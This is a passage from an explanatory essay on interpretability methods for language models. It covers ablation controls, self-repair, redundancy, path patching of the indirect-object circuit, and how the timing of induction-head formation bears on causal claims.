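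Wang found an extreme case of unspecific damage while measuring the induction gain. Each prompt consists of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and the gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Deleting two randomly chosen directions from the residual stream at every layer removed at most 3% of the gain in six models, but 60–98% in a seventh, GPT-Neo. There is no reason to think those random directions implement induction, so a large effect in GPT-Neo means little unless it clearly exceeds the effect of random deletions. Wang left the model out of that comparison. This case shows why researchers should also ablate, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers.

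The same experiments show why the damage has to be specific to the capability. Wang used the model's weights to choose two directions that seemed important for induction, and deleting them destroyed 82–96% of the gain in all six models. But the loss on ordinary text also rose, by a considerable 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and by 9.7 nats in Pythia-2.8B. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the deletion removed nearly all of Pythia's ability to predict text, including induction.

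Ablation alone cannot establish that the component does the computation. In the example above, zero-ablating the previous-token head severely damages performance, even though that head only supplies an input to the computation.

The induction gain and the in-context learning score are both differences between two losses, and a difference can improve while the model gets worse. When Wang deleted the two directions with the largest activations in GPT-2 large, the induction gain went up by 19% while the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.8 nats. Olsson and colleagues similarly found that ablating heads other than induction heads increased in-context learning in most cases. They explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so the context makes more of a difference when an ablation damages the general knowledge. Reporting the two losses separately avoids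 this problem. Wang did so for the directions chosen from the weights and found that the loss on the second block had risen to the level of the first, which means that copying had stopped.

### Leftover heads and sudden lesions

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra describes how ablating a component could harm a network even though the component is no longer useful. Her example is BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that pruning heads of this kind did more damage than pruning others. Saphra counts this as causal evidence but thinks it could mislead. The heads might emerge early in training, and the network might later develop a more complex representation that does not rely on them. By then, the heads could be entangled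 with the rest of the network, in groups of components that generate noise and cancel it, so pruning them would damage the model even though they were vestigial.

In the simplest version, the old head writes a vector $n$ and a later component writes $-n$, so together they have no net effect. Setting the head's output to zero leaves $-n$ in the residual stream, and the model gets worse. Ablating both would do no harm.

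How plausible this is depends on where the later component gets its signal. If it reads $n$ from the residual stream, ablating the head also removes its input, and the cancelling stops. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a lot of cancellation of this kind. In five of the seven model families they examined, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, the opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion. If a layer cancelled in this way were ablated, little of the cancelling output would remain.

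Saphra's argument therefore works best when the cancelling component computes $n$ separately, or when $n$ is the same for every text. In the constant case, mean ablation avoids the damage because it leaves the head's average output in place. Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers, so their results do not show what happens with a single leftover head.

Saphra also reports that, across 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds, how well the heads tracked grammar did not correlate significantly with either the model's loss or its score on a grammar test. This is roughly what we would expect if the heads mattered less than pruning suggests. But Saphra warns that random differences between seeds may be too small to show an effect, so the result is weak evidence that the heads are vestigial.

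Neuroscientists face a similar problem, and they can compare suddenly inactivating a brain area with permanently lesioning it. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* recounts that suddenly inactivating motor or sensory areas of the forebrain can cause severe deficits in behaviour, yet animals with permanent lesions are sometimes unaffected or recover within days. Otchy and colleagues (2015) traced one such case in songbirds. Inactivating one forebrain region disrupted the birds' song by disturbing the activity of a second area downstream, and the song recovered once the downstream area had adjusted its activity. The first region apparently helped the second function normally but was not necessary for the song itself.

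Ablation at the end of training is more like the sudden inactivation, because the other weights stay fixed. The closest equivalent of a lesion followed by recovery would be to ablate the component and then train the network further. If performance returned after very little training, we would suspect that the ablation had mainly disrupted components downstream.

However, recovery is also ambiguous, because the area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have learned to compensate. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on the auditory cortex, notes that deficits are often most severe soon after the inactivation and keep changing for a long time. An area can therefore look essential on the first day and dispensable a month later, and we can't infer from either measurement alone what it did in the healthy animal.

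### When ablation does no damage

An ablation with no effect is just as hard to interpret. The component may have no role, the network may have compensated during the forward pass, or another component may already have been doing the same job.

The first kind of compensation is self-repair, in which later components change their activity and partly offset the ablation. McGrath and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other activations held at their normal values. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

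They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effect of every later layer again. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that contributes 1.0 to the logit would thus lower the logit by only about 0.3.

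This figure combines two responses, and only one of them involves a substitute. Some attention layers increased their contribution. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when an attention layer was no longer raising it. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to a logit and an MLP layer then subtracts half of whatever it added. Ablating the attention layer lowers the logit by 1 instead of 2, although no other layer has replaced its contribution. The balance between the two responses shifted with depth, and for ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers. The 70% therefore overstates how replaceable a layer is.

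It is unclear why a network should be robust to damage that never occurs in use. Researchers who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off activations. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as the general cause because their model was trained without it. They conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which would make robustness useful then, but they have not tested this.

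Patrawala and colleagues found a related response in 2026. When they removed a layer's entire contribution, the next layer often changed from opposing that contribution to supplying some of it, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that does not occur in training or normal use, and that the response may be unrelated to the ordinary cancellation between layers. The caution applies to self-repair in general, since we cannot infer from a network's response to damage that the later layer was doing the same job beforehand.

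When some brain cells are silenced, the cells that become active in their place do not necessarily take over their function. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, who silenced the hippocampal cells that had been active when animals were in a place associated with cocaine. Other cells that had been quiet became active instead, but the animals lost their preference for the place.

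Redundancy can hide a component's role even without such a response. Suppose that the simplified model above has two induction heads, each of which raises B's logit by 5. The loss on B is then almost zero. Ablating either head alone raises the loss by 0.53 nats, and ablating both raises it by 4.66, so the separate effects add up to less than a quarter of the joint effect. Neither head changes its activity when the other is ablated. The sum falls short because the second head adds little probability when B is already the likely answer.

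Eye movement control in primates is a biological example. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the circuit that moves the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, permanent damage to either area alone causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one. A researcher who lesioned only one area at a time and tested the animals after they recovered would have concluded that neither area mattered.

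Wang's study of GPT-2 small, published in August 2026, compares ablations of a small and a large group of heads. For each pair of heads, Wang used the weights to calculate how closely the directions that one head writes to match the directions that the other reads from. A clustering algorithm then divided the strongly connected heads into communities. One community of 30 heads, out of 144 in the model, contained all five heads that a behavioural test had identified as induction heads. Wang mean-ablated different groups and measured how much of the induction gain disappeared:

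| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Share of the induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| The five identified induction heads | 60.8% |
| The full community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
| Random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

The controls make it very unlikely that removing an arbitrary set of 30 heads would have had the same effect. The first row shows that the five heads matter a great deal, but that a substantial part of the model's copying ability survives without them. Ablating any one of the other 25 heads has almost no effect, and Wang concludes that these heads contain redundant mechanisms that the usual test for induction heads misses.

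Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but some of the 25 heads may provide input to the five induction heads instead of duplicating their work. For instance, several previous-token heads might feed the five, and any one of them might be dispensable while the others remain. Ablating the 25 heads together and leaving the five intact would help distinguish these possibilities. Copying should continue nearly as well as before if the 25 mostly duplicate the five, and collapse if they mostly provide input to them.

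How much to ablate therefore matters as much as what to replace it with. The review of auditory cortex research describes the same dilemma. Inactivating tissue beyond the target area can exaggerate the area's importance, and sparing part of the target can hide it. If Wang had ablated only the five heads, a reader might have attributed the remaining 39% to some mechanism other than induction. But the full community may include heads that contribute to copying only indirectly.

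### The 2022 head ablations

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations for their 2022 study. In each small model, they ablated one head at a time at checkpoints throughout training. They found that, from the start of the abrupt transition to the end of training, almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads.

They are confident in this result because of how those models are built. The models have no MLP layers, so apart from a final rescaling, the logits are a sum of one term for the current token and others for the attention heads. The current token's term does not depend on earlier tokens, so all in-context learning must come through the heads. With the attention patterns fixed, each head also acts linearly, so ablating it subtracts every term in which it appears. The effects of ablating heads separately should then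 add up fairly well, although softmax and the final rescaling make this inexact. If two heads do similar things, the rescaling can partly mask the importance of each.

In small models with MLP layers, ablating induction heads also reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues regard this as strong causal evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive evidence that they are its main source. In these models, in-context learning can depend on interactions between heads and MLP layers, so it is no longer a simple sum of contributions. A head might appear important only because removing it disrupts neurons calibrated to its usual output. It might also appear unimportant because an MLP layer that normally uses two heads can still work with one. Since ablation can overstate or understate a head's role, we cannot correct for these errors by adjusting the result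 in one direction.

A few heads did not fit the pattern. Ablating one induction head in a six-layer model with MLP layers increased in-context learning. In a six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed in the later half of training, and ablating it looked much like undoing the transition. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either result. These exceptions are a reason to check each head's effect directly, even if the head has passed the behavioural test for induction.

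"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) reports no ablations of heads in its full-scale models, mainly because they would have required too much computation. The paper estimates that the computation needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters would need about ten thousand times as much. Its case for induction heads in large models therefore rests on other evidence.

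### From the finished model back to the loss drop

One of the 2022 analyses connects ablation with the transition more closely. Olsson and colleagues recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and the end of the transition, then checked whether ablating a head changed those losses in the same direction or the opposite one. Ablating induction heads changed them in the opposite direction, so tokens that had become easier to predict during the transition tended to become harder again.

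This is better evidence about development than a fall in the overall score, because many kinds of damage could lower the score, but few would mainly affect the predictions that had just improved. But a researcher needs two more premises to conclude that the heads' formation caused the loss to drop.

One assumption is that the component had the same role when the loss fell as it has in the model under test. A head might form early for one purpose and acquire another later, or it might become important only after other components have learned to use its output. Researchers can test this assumption by repeating the ablation at checkpoints from when the loss fell.

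The rest of the network may also change how it responds to an ablation during training, even if the ablated component stays the same. Patrawala and colleagues looked for their cancelling mechanism in checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an openly documented language model. They saw no consistent sign of it at 5% of training. By 21%, it had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. In such a model, ablating the same head could have different effects early in training and at the end, because different layers would be correcting for its absence.

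The other premise is that no substitute would have formed if the component had been missing from the start. An ablation cannot test this at any checkpoint, because it leaves all the other weights as they are. The lack of a backup in the finished model is also weak evidence for it. Once an induction head predicts repeated text well, the loss on that text is low, and a second head could reduce it only slightly. If the first head had never formed, the loss would have stayed high, and training would have kept pushing the network toward another solution.

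Finding a backup is somewhat more informative, because it shows that training can produce a second component able to do the same job. But the backup developed in a network that already had the original, and may have depended on it. The 25 additional heads in Wang's community might have learned to copy without the five induction heads, or they might have been able to do so only after those five had formed.

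The two premises support different readings of the developmental claim. If the component already had its role when the loss fell, it is reasonable to say it helped produce the drop in that run. The conclusion that the drop would not have happened without the component also requires the premise about substitutes.

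## What path patching adds

An ablation removes everything a head sends to the rest of the network, so ablating a head that carries out a computation can do the same damage as ablating one that only supplies its input. Path patching can separate the two cases because the researcher changes only the signal from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver).

### The procedure

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out which heads in a language model depend on which others. (The first author is not the Wang who studied communities of heads in 2026.) They start from a clean prompt and a contrasting prompt with the same structure but without the information under study.

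1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender the output it had on the contrasting prompt. Hold every other attention head at its clean output, so that the change cannot reach the receiver through a third head.
3. Record what arrives at the receiver. This can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.
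4. Run the clean prompt once more and insert only the recorded signal at the receiver. Let all later components respond as usual.
5. Measure how much the output changes, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Step 2 still recomputes the MLP layers, so a "direct" route in this study can pass through MLP layers but not through another head. Freezing the MLP layers as well would test a narrower route.

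*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes from input to output and also reversed the test. The researcher lists the routes thought to matter and feeds a different text to all the others. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same.

Testing every route separately takes a lot of computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching, with only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. These estimates are linear approximations, so the important ones are worth confirming by actual patching.

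### Direct and indirect effects

Let $s$ be the sender's output on the clean prompt and $s'$ its output on the contrasting one. Let $r(s)$ be the receiver's output when the sender's is $s$, and let $Y(s, r)$ be the loss, with everything else as it is on the clean prompt. The total, direct and indirect effects of the change are

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(s', r(s')) - Y(s, r(s))$$
$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(s', r(s)) - Y(s, r(s))$$
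$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(s, r(s')) - Y(s, r(s))$$

The direct effect bypasses the receiver, which keeps its clean output. The indirect effect passes only through the receiver.

Suppose the simplified two-layer model above processes a text that contains A B and later A again, and a contrasting text has D in place of the first A. On the contrasting text, the previous-token head writes D at B's position. If we patch this signal into the induction head's keys, the query for A finds no match, the induction head no longer promotes B, and the loss rises from 0.54 to 4.66. Patching it into the induction head's values changes nothing, because the value at that position encodes B, which comes from the token itself. Patching the previous-token head's direct path to the logits also changes nothing, because the head writes the same thing at the final position on both texts. The whole effect of 4.13 nats therefore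 passes through the keys. Under mean ablation with preserved attention patterns, the previous-token head had an effect of zero.

The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. If we use zeros for $s'$ instead of the output on another text, the direct route also loses the fixed vector that lowers the logits of unused tokens. The direct effect is then 1.51 nats and the indirect effect 4.13, but the total is 6.37. The remaining 0.73 comes from the softmax, which makes the effect of losing both signals larger than the sum of the effects of losing each one separately.

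### The textbook circuit in a trained model

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model trained on web text. Attention patterns pointed to one previous-token head and two induction heads. On the simplest account, only three kinds of route into the induction heads matter: keys that come through the previous-token head, queries that come straight from the current token, and values that come straight from the token to be copied. They scored this hypothesis $H$ by the proportion of the heads' effect that it explained,

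$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_H - L|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_0 - L|}$$

Here $L$ is the normal loss on a token, $L_H$ is the loss when the supposedly unimportant routes receive input from another text, and $L_0$ is the loss when all routes through the induction heads receive input from another text.

The three kinds of route together explained only 28.2%. Some first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Including those routes raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing matches on up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the two induction heads also seemed to promote tokens that had appeared earlier, whatever had come before them, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. With routes for parroting included, the hypothesis explained 73.5%.

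The simple account is therefore incomplete even for the kind of model Elhage and colleagues devised it for. An estimate of induction's effect based on ablating that head would have included the effect of parroting.

### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", who appears twice. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two, called the logit difference, was 3.56. The contrasting prompts contained three unrelated names, so they had no single right answer. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly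 because success is easy to score.

The researchers worked backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads with a strong direct route to the output, then for heads that fed those heads' queries, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
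| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and also pass on the position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
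| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Further evidence supports most of the classes. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers passed a name's representation through these heads' value and output matrices, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry information about both the repeated name and its position. Reversing both signals moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

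Two of the induction heads clearly pass the standard test on repeated random tokens, and path patching into their keys led back to two previous-token heads, as the textbook mechanism predicts. But the induction heads play an unexpected role in this task, affecting the answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads, where their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

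Ablation alone would have shown that the task depends on the induction heads, and a reader would have assumed that they were copying the next token. A route-level result allows a stronger claim about implementation because it specifies where the signal goes, which is a prediction that can fail. It also helps with the premise that a component carries out a computation rather than merely supplying an input, but it doesn't settle that premise, because a route shows where information travels and not what the receiver does with it. Wang and colleagues needed the additional tests to support their descriptions, and they did not investigate how the induction heads produce the pointer.

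The 26 heads also do not fully explain how the model does the task. When the researchers mean-ablated all the other heads, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. However, this test left the MLP layers intact, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. A search for the worst case found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, with a gap of up to 87% of the original logit difference. Heads outside the circuit can evidently do part of the task too.

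### When routes and whole components disagree

The results of path patching and ablation differ most clearly for the name movers. Each had a large direct effect on the logits under path patching, but when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The two results differ because path patching to the logits holds all the other heads at their clean outputs, while ablation lets the outputs of later heads change. After the ablation, heads that had contributed little to the answer became its main contributors. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly followed the repeated name. The negative name movers also subtracted less from the answer, and one began to add to it, so part of the self-repair did not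 come from backup heads replacing the ablated ones.

The direct effect is better evidence of what produces the answer in the intact model. The ablation tests whether the model could still produce the answer without the name movers.

A component can also affect the output only through other components. The previous-token heads affect the answer through the keys of the induction heads, so a researcher who measured only direct routes to the logits could overlook them. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found an extreme case in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head that lowers the repeated name's logit puts 0.93 of its attention on the second mention of that name. Replacing the output of the first MLP layer with its output on a prompt without the repetition reduced that attention to 0.68. Changing only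 the direct connection from that layer to the head had no effect on the attention, so the influence must pass through components in between, which Dahiya and Blondin did not identify.

Opposed routes can also hide a component's importance. Two duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small help the model through the values of the S-inhibition heads and hurt it through their keys. Ablating one of these heads measures only the net effect, which would be zero if the routes cancelled exactly. Path patching can also miss the head's importance if the researcher patches both routes together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that their method treats a set of cancelling routes as unimportant.

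They also warn that a set of routes can pass their test without being complete. Suppose five identical heads decide an answer by majority vote. Any three of them determine the result, so a hypothesis that lists only three heads would explain all the behaviour.

The result also depends on the contrasting prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts that end in a number and a hyphen, such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. When they corrupted the input to one head with random noise, this fell to 82.5%. When they patched in the head's output for a different number, it was 88.0%. The head apparently helps the model recognise that there is a number, but not which number it is. A researcher who tried only one of these contrasts could call the head important or irrelevant, depending on which one.

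### Following the task through training

Because path patching leaves the weights fixed, the identical-weights argument applies to it as much as to ablation. A route can also form after the components at both ends, for instance if the receiver used a different sender at first. To find out when the route formed, a researcher would have to repeat the patching at earlier checkpoints.

Much can change during training before a circuit is finished. Dahiya and Blondin followed indirect object identification through the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as how often the right name had a higher logit than the repeated one, so chance is 50%. In the smallest model, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 before rising to near 100%. The loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68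 at step 10,000. Nine other training runs of the same size, with different seeds, data orders or initial weights, had a similar dip in accuracy.

The dip is in the preference between two unlikely words. At the dip's lowest point, the 160M model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and on almost all prompts its top prediction was neither name. A failure this narrow would barely change the average loss.

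To locate the cause, Dahiya and Blondin took a band of early layers at the second mention of the repeated name and replaced the residual stream there with its state from a prompt that had a different name in that position. This improved the logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 but reduced it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length had nearly the same effects, so the effects came from disrupting the state rather than from introducing another name. The effect did not change sign at any other position they tested.

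The researchers then looked for heads causing the wrong preference. They picked 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model, using separate prompts for selection, and replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over prompts without a repeated name. The logit difference improved by 0.80 at the lowest point, and by 0.29 and 0.38 in the larger models. The next test was closer to path patching, because it changed only the values that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' support shifted to whichever name was substituted, which is good evidence that these heads copy names.

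At later checkpoints, replacing the same heads' outputs had a much smaller effect and did not consistently help. In a related test on the 160M model, replacing the group's output eventually made the answer worse. An ablation at the end of training would therefore have given the wrong sign for these heads' earlier harmful effect.

The head that lowers the repeated name's logit has a different history. At the end of training, ablating it reduces the 160M model's logit difference by 2.66, although accuracy stays at 78%. At step 2,000 it put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention, and by step 3,000 it put 85% there. So it was barely lowering the repeated name's logit while the loss on ordinary text fell by about 0.6 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A researcher who found this head in the finished model and credited its suppression with that drop would be wrong. Dahiya and Blondin saw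 the same order in two GPT-2 models, where the future suppressing head, a different one in each run, had almost no effect at step 1,500.

### Patching from one checkpoint into another

Dahiya and Blondin also copied the suppressing head's final query, key, value and output weights into the checkpoint at the lowest point of the dip, leaving all other weights unchanged. In the 160M model, this raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap to the finished model. In the larger models, it closed 68% and 41%. Copying a random set of eight other heads closed at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the model below chance, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just strengthen the one it had.

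They also inserted the finished head's activations without its weights. This raised the logit difference in the 160M model by 0.58, compared with 0.01 for a control head with output of similar size. The weight transplant is the harder test because the head has to compute its output from the early network's own activations, whereas inserting activations gives the early network an output that the finished network has already computed.

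Both experiments show that what the head eventually learned would help an earlier version of the network. They don't show what the network would have learned without the head, because it isn't trained afterwards and so can't form a substitute.

In the two-parameter model without decay, $u_1$ ends at 0.8. Transplanting this value into the model at the start of training lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.02, closing 96% of the gap between initial and final loss. Yet a model trained without $u_1$ also reaches zero loss. With decay, $u_1$ ends at zero, so transplanting it has no effect, even though its growth produced 80% of the drop in loss, as measured by allocated loss change. The result of a transplant therefore does not establish whether training needed a component or how much of the drop that component produced.

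A transplant may also fail because the component needs others that have not formed yet. An induction head copied into a checkpoint without a previous-token head would have nothing to match. The reverse transplant, which copies a head's early weights into the finished model, is close to an end-of-training ablation that replaces the head's output with the early head's output. The rest of the network would still have developed alongside the later version of the head.

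Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useful only once the model has started to promote the repeated name, or the training data may determine the order. They say that distinguishing these explanations would require changing the data, or intervening during training to alter how copying develops and measuring the effect on suppression.

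They took a step in this direction by training eight-layer models on Wikipedia text mixed with different amounts of the naming task. Models that never saw the task did not learn it. When the task made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped below chance and then recovered, in all three runs at each level. At 30% there was no dip, although final accuracy in the main run was lower, at 76% compared with about 90%. Models can therefore learn the task without the dip. But changing the data affected every component at once, so we cannot tell from these runs whether suppression would have developed if the copying heads had never formed.

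## What the timing of a component's formation shows

Researchers can find out when a component formed by examining a series of checkpoints, but not by ablating or patching the finished model. They can then compare that time with when the loss dropped. The component may form before, during or after the drop, and the order matters differently for developmental causal claims and ablation claims.

### Before, during or after the drop

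A component that forms only after the loss has dropped cannot have caused the drop. This is the firmest conclusion that timing allows. The component may still implement the capability in the trained network, since a late component can take over a capability the network already had. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives an example from eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy begins to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the solved examples demonstrate, appear at around step 16,000. They cannot have started the improvement, but they could have contributed to later gains, because accuracy kept rising throughout training.

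If the component forms before the drop, the developmental claim is still possible, but anyone making it has to explain the delay. The component might have been useless until another one formed, or something else might have masked its effect. Without such an explanation, the two events may be unrelated. An early component also cannot implement the capability alone, unless something kept the test from detecting the capability.

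If a component directly causes a capability to improve, the two changes should usually coincide. For example, the loss on repeated text should fall as soon as a head starts to copy. The changes would also coincide if they had a common cause, or if some other change lowered the loss and made the component useful, and gradient descent then built it quickly. A coincidence mildly supports the implementation claim at that moment in training. It is weak evidence about the finished model unless the researcher follows both the component and the capability to the end of training.

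### From coincidence to cause

Olsson and colleagues set out the argument for a causal link in their 2022 study. The two sharp transitions occur together in many models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, and the simplest explanation is that the induction heads drive the improvement. They did not regard this as proof, because the argument needs several premises:

- The coincidence is real, and not a product of chance or coarse measurement.
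- No third change produced both the heads and the improvement.
- The improvement depended on the heads, and not the other way round.
- The heads account for the whole improvement, or at least for most of it.

The first problem they raised was coarse measurement. At most one checkpoint of each large model falls inside the window, so two changes 2 billion tokens apart could both first appear at the same checkpoint.

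Seeing two changes coincide in many models may also be weaker evidence against chance than the number of models suggests. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. If so, models that share those settings should form their heads at the same point in training. If another change depends on the same settings and coincides with the heads' formation in one of these models, it would do so in all of them, however many a researcher trains.

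Olsson and colleagues suggested that the common cause might be models learning, during this window, to compose layers through the residual stream. That would make induction heads possible, along with many other mechanisms that need several heads. One-layer models have no layers to compose, so the absence of the transition in them is consistent with this explanation. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay that matched the window, although the window may overlap with the initial rise in the learning rate. The data could also be a common cause. Aoyama and colleagues found that the formation of induction heads depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second. Training on repetitive text might also favor other ways of using the context.

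Other changes happen while a component forms. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which induction heads and heads with syntactic attention patterns formed in the same window. The model's predictions also matched human reading times best around that point. Timing alone links the induction heads to this peak just as it links them to any gain in in-context learning.

In a small enough model, a researcher can rule out a common cause by training only the component's parameters and holding everything else fixed. Muşat and colleagues described their simplified transformer with 19 parameters, then trained only the three that make up an induction head. The head still emerged, slightly sooner than before. This is strong evidence that the head can form without changes in the other 16, but researchers have no such short, complete list of parameters for a language model.

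An abrupt change can also be a poor guide to when its cause occurred. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), induction scores jumped within a short window, but the training samples that most influenced the induction heads were spread evenly over the run. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples inside the window. According to the paper, training gradually accumulates what the heads need until it reaches a threshold. Such a slow process could trigger both the heads and some other improvement, and a researcher who examined only the window would miss this shared cause.

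Even if the heads caused part of the improvement, timing does not show how much. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in the window, but they call it naive to credit the heads with all of it. Any other mechanism that formed at the same time could have contributed.

Olsson and colleagues' last caution concerns the period after the transition, when the in-context learning score stays at about 0.4 nats. If, for example, the losses at tokens 50 and 500 fall from 4.0 and 3.6 just after the transition to 3.0 and 2.6 at the end of training, the score does not change, even though the loss at token 500 has fallen by another nat. They suspect that a fixed gain is harder to achieve from a lower baseline, so new mechanisms may have joined the induction heads or replaced them. They therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the transition than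 at the end of training.

### Thresholds and checkpoints

Whether two changes coincide depends partly on how the researcher dates them. Suppose that a head's prefix-matching score rises steadily from zero at step 1,000 to its final value at step 2,000. The model's gain in in-context learning also rises steadily, but only between steps 1,300 and 1,700. The researcher defines the onset of each as the first checkpoint at which it has reached a chosen share of its final value:

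| Threshold | Head reaches it | Gain reaches it | Checkpoint every 100 steps | Checkpoint every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | step 1,100 | step 1,340 | head 300 steps earlier | same checkpoint |
| 50% | step 1,500 | step 1,500 | same checkpoint | same checkpoint |
| 90% | step 1,900 | step 1,660 | head 200 steps later | same checkpoint |

With frequent checkpoints, the researcher can get any of the three orders from the same run by changing the threshold. With a checkpoint only every 500 steps, the events appear to coincide at every threshold.

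More frequent checkpoints help, but researchers have to save them during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public Pythia checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 too far apart to follow the formation of induction heads. The study therefore trained its own 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps, which would be far more expensive with a large model.

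A researcher can also fix the rules for dating onsets in advance, or check that the order of onsets survives a change of rule. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) fixes its rules in advance, and distinguishes signals that cross a threshold once from those that stay above it for 500 steps. The study was also meant to control for when each network memorised its training data, but this was impossible because all runs of a given task memorised at the same checkpoint. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports the same order of onsets for training segments of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps.

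A gradual improvement in behaviour can also look abrupt under an all-or-nothing score. If a model has to get ten tokens in a row right, and its chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that reports of suddenly emerging abilities were artefacts of such scores. Barez and colleagues accept this for some cases but not all, since sharp changes also occur in continuous measures.

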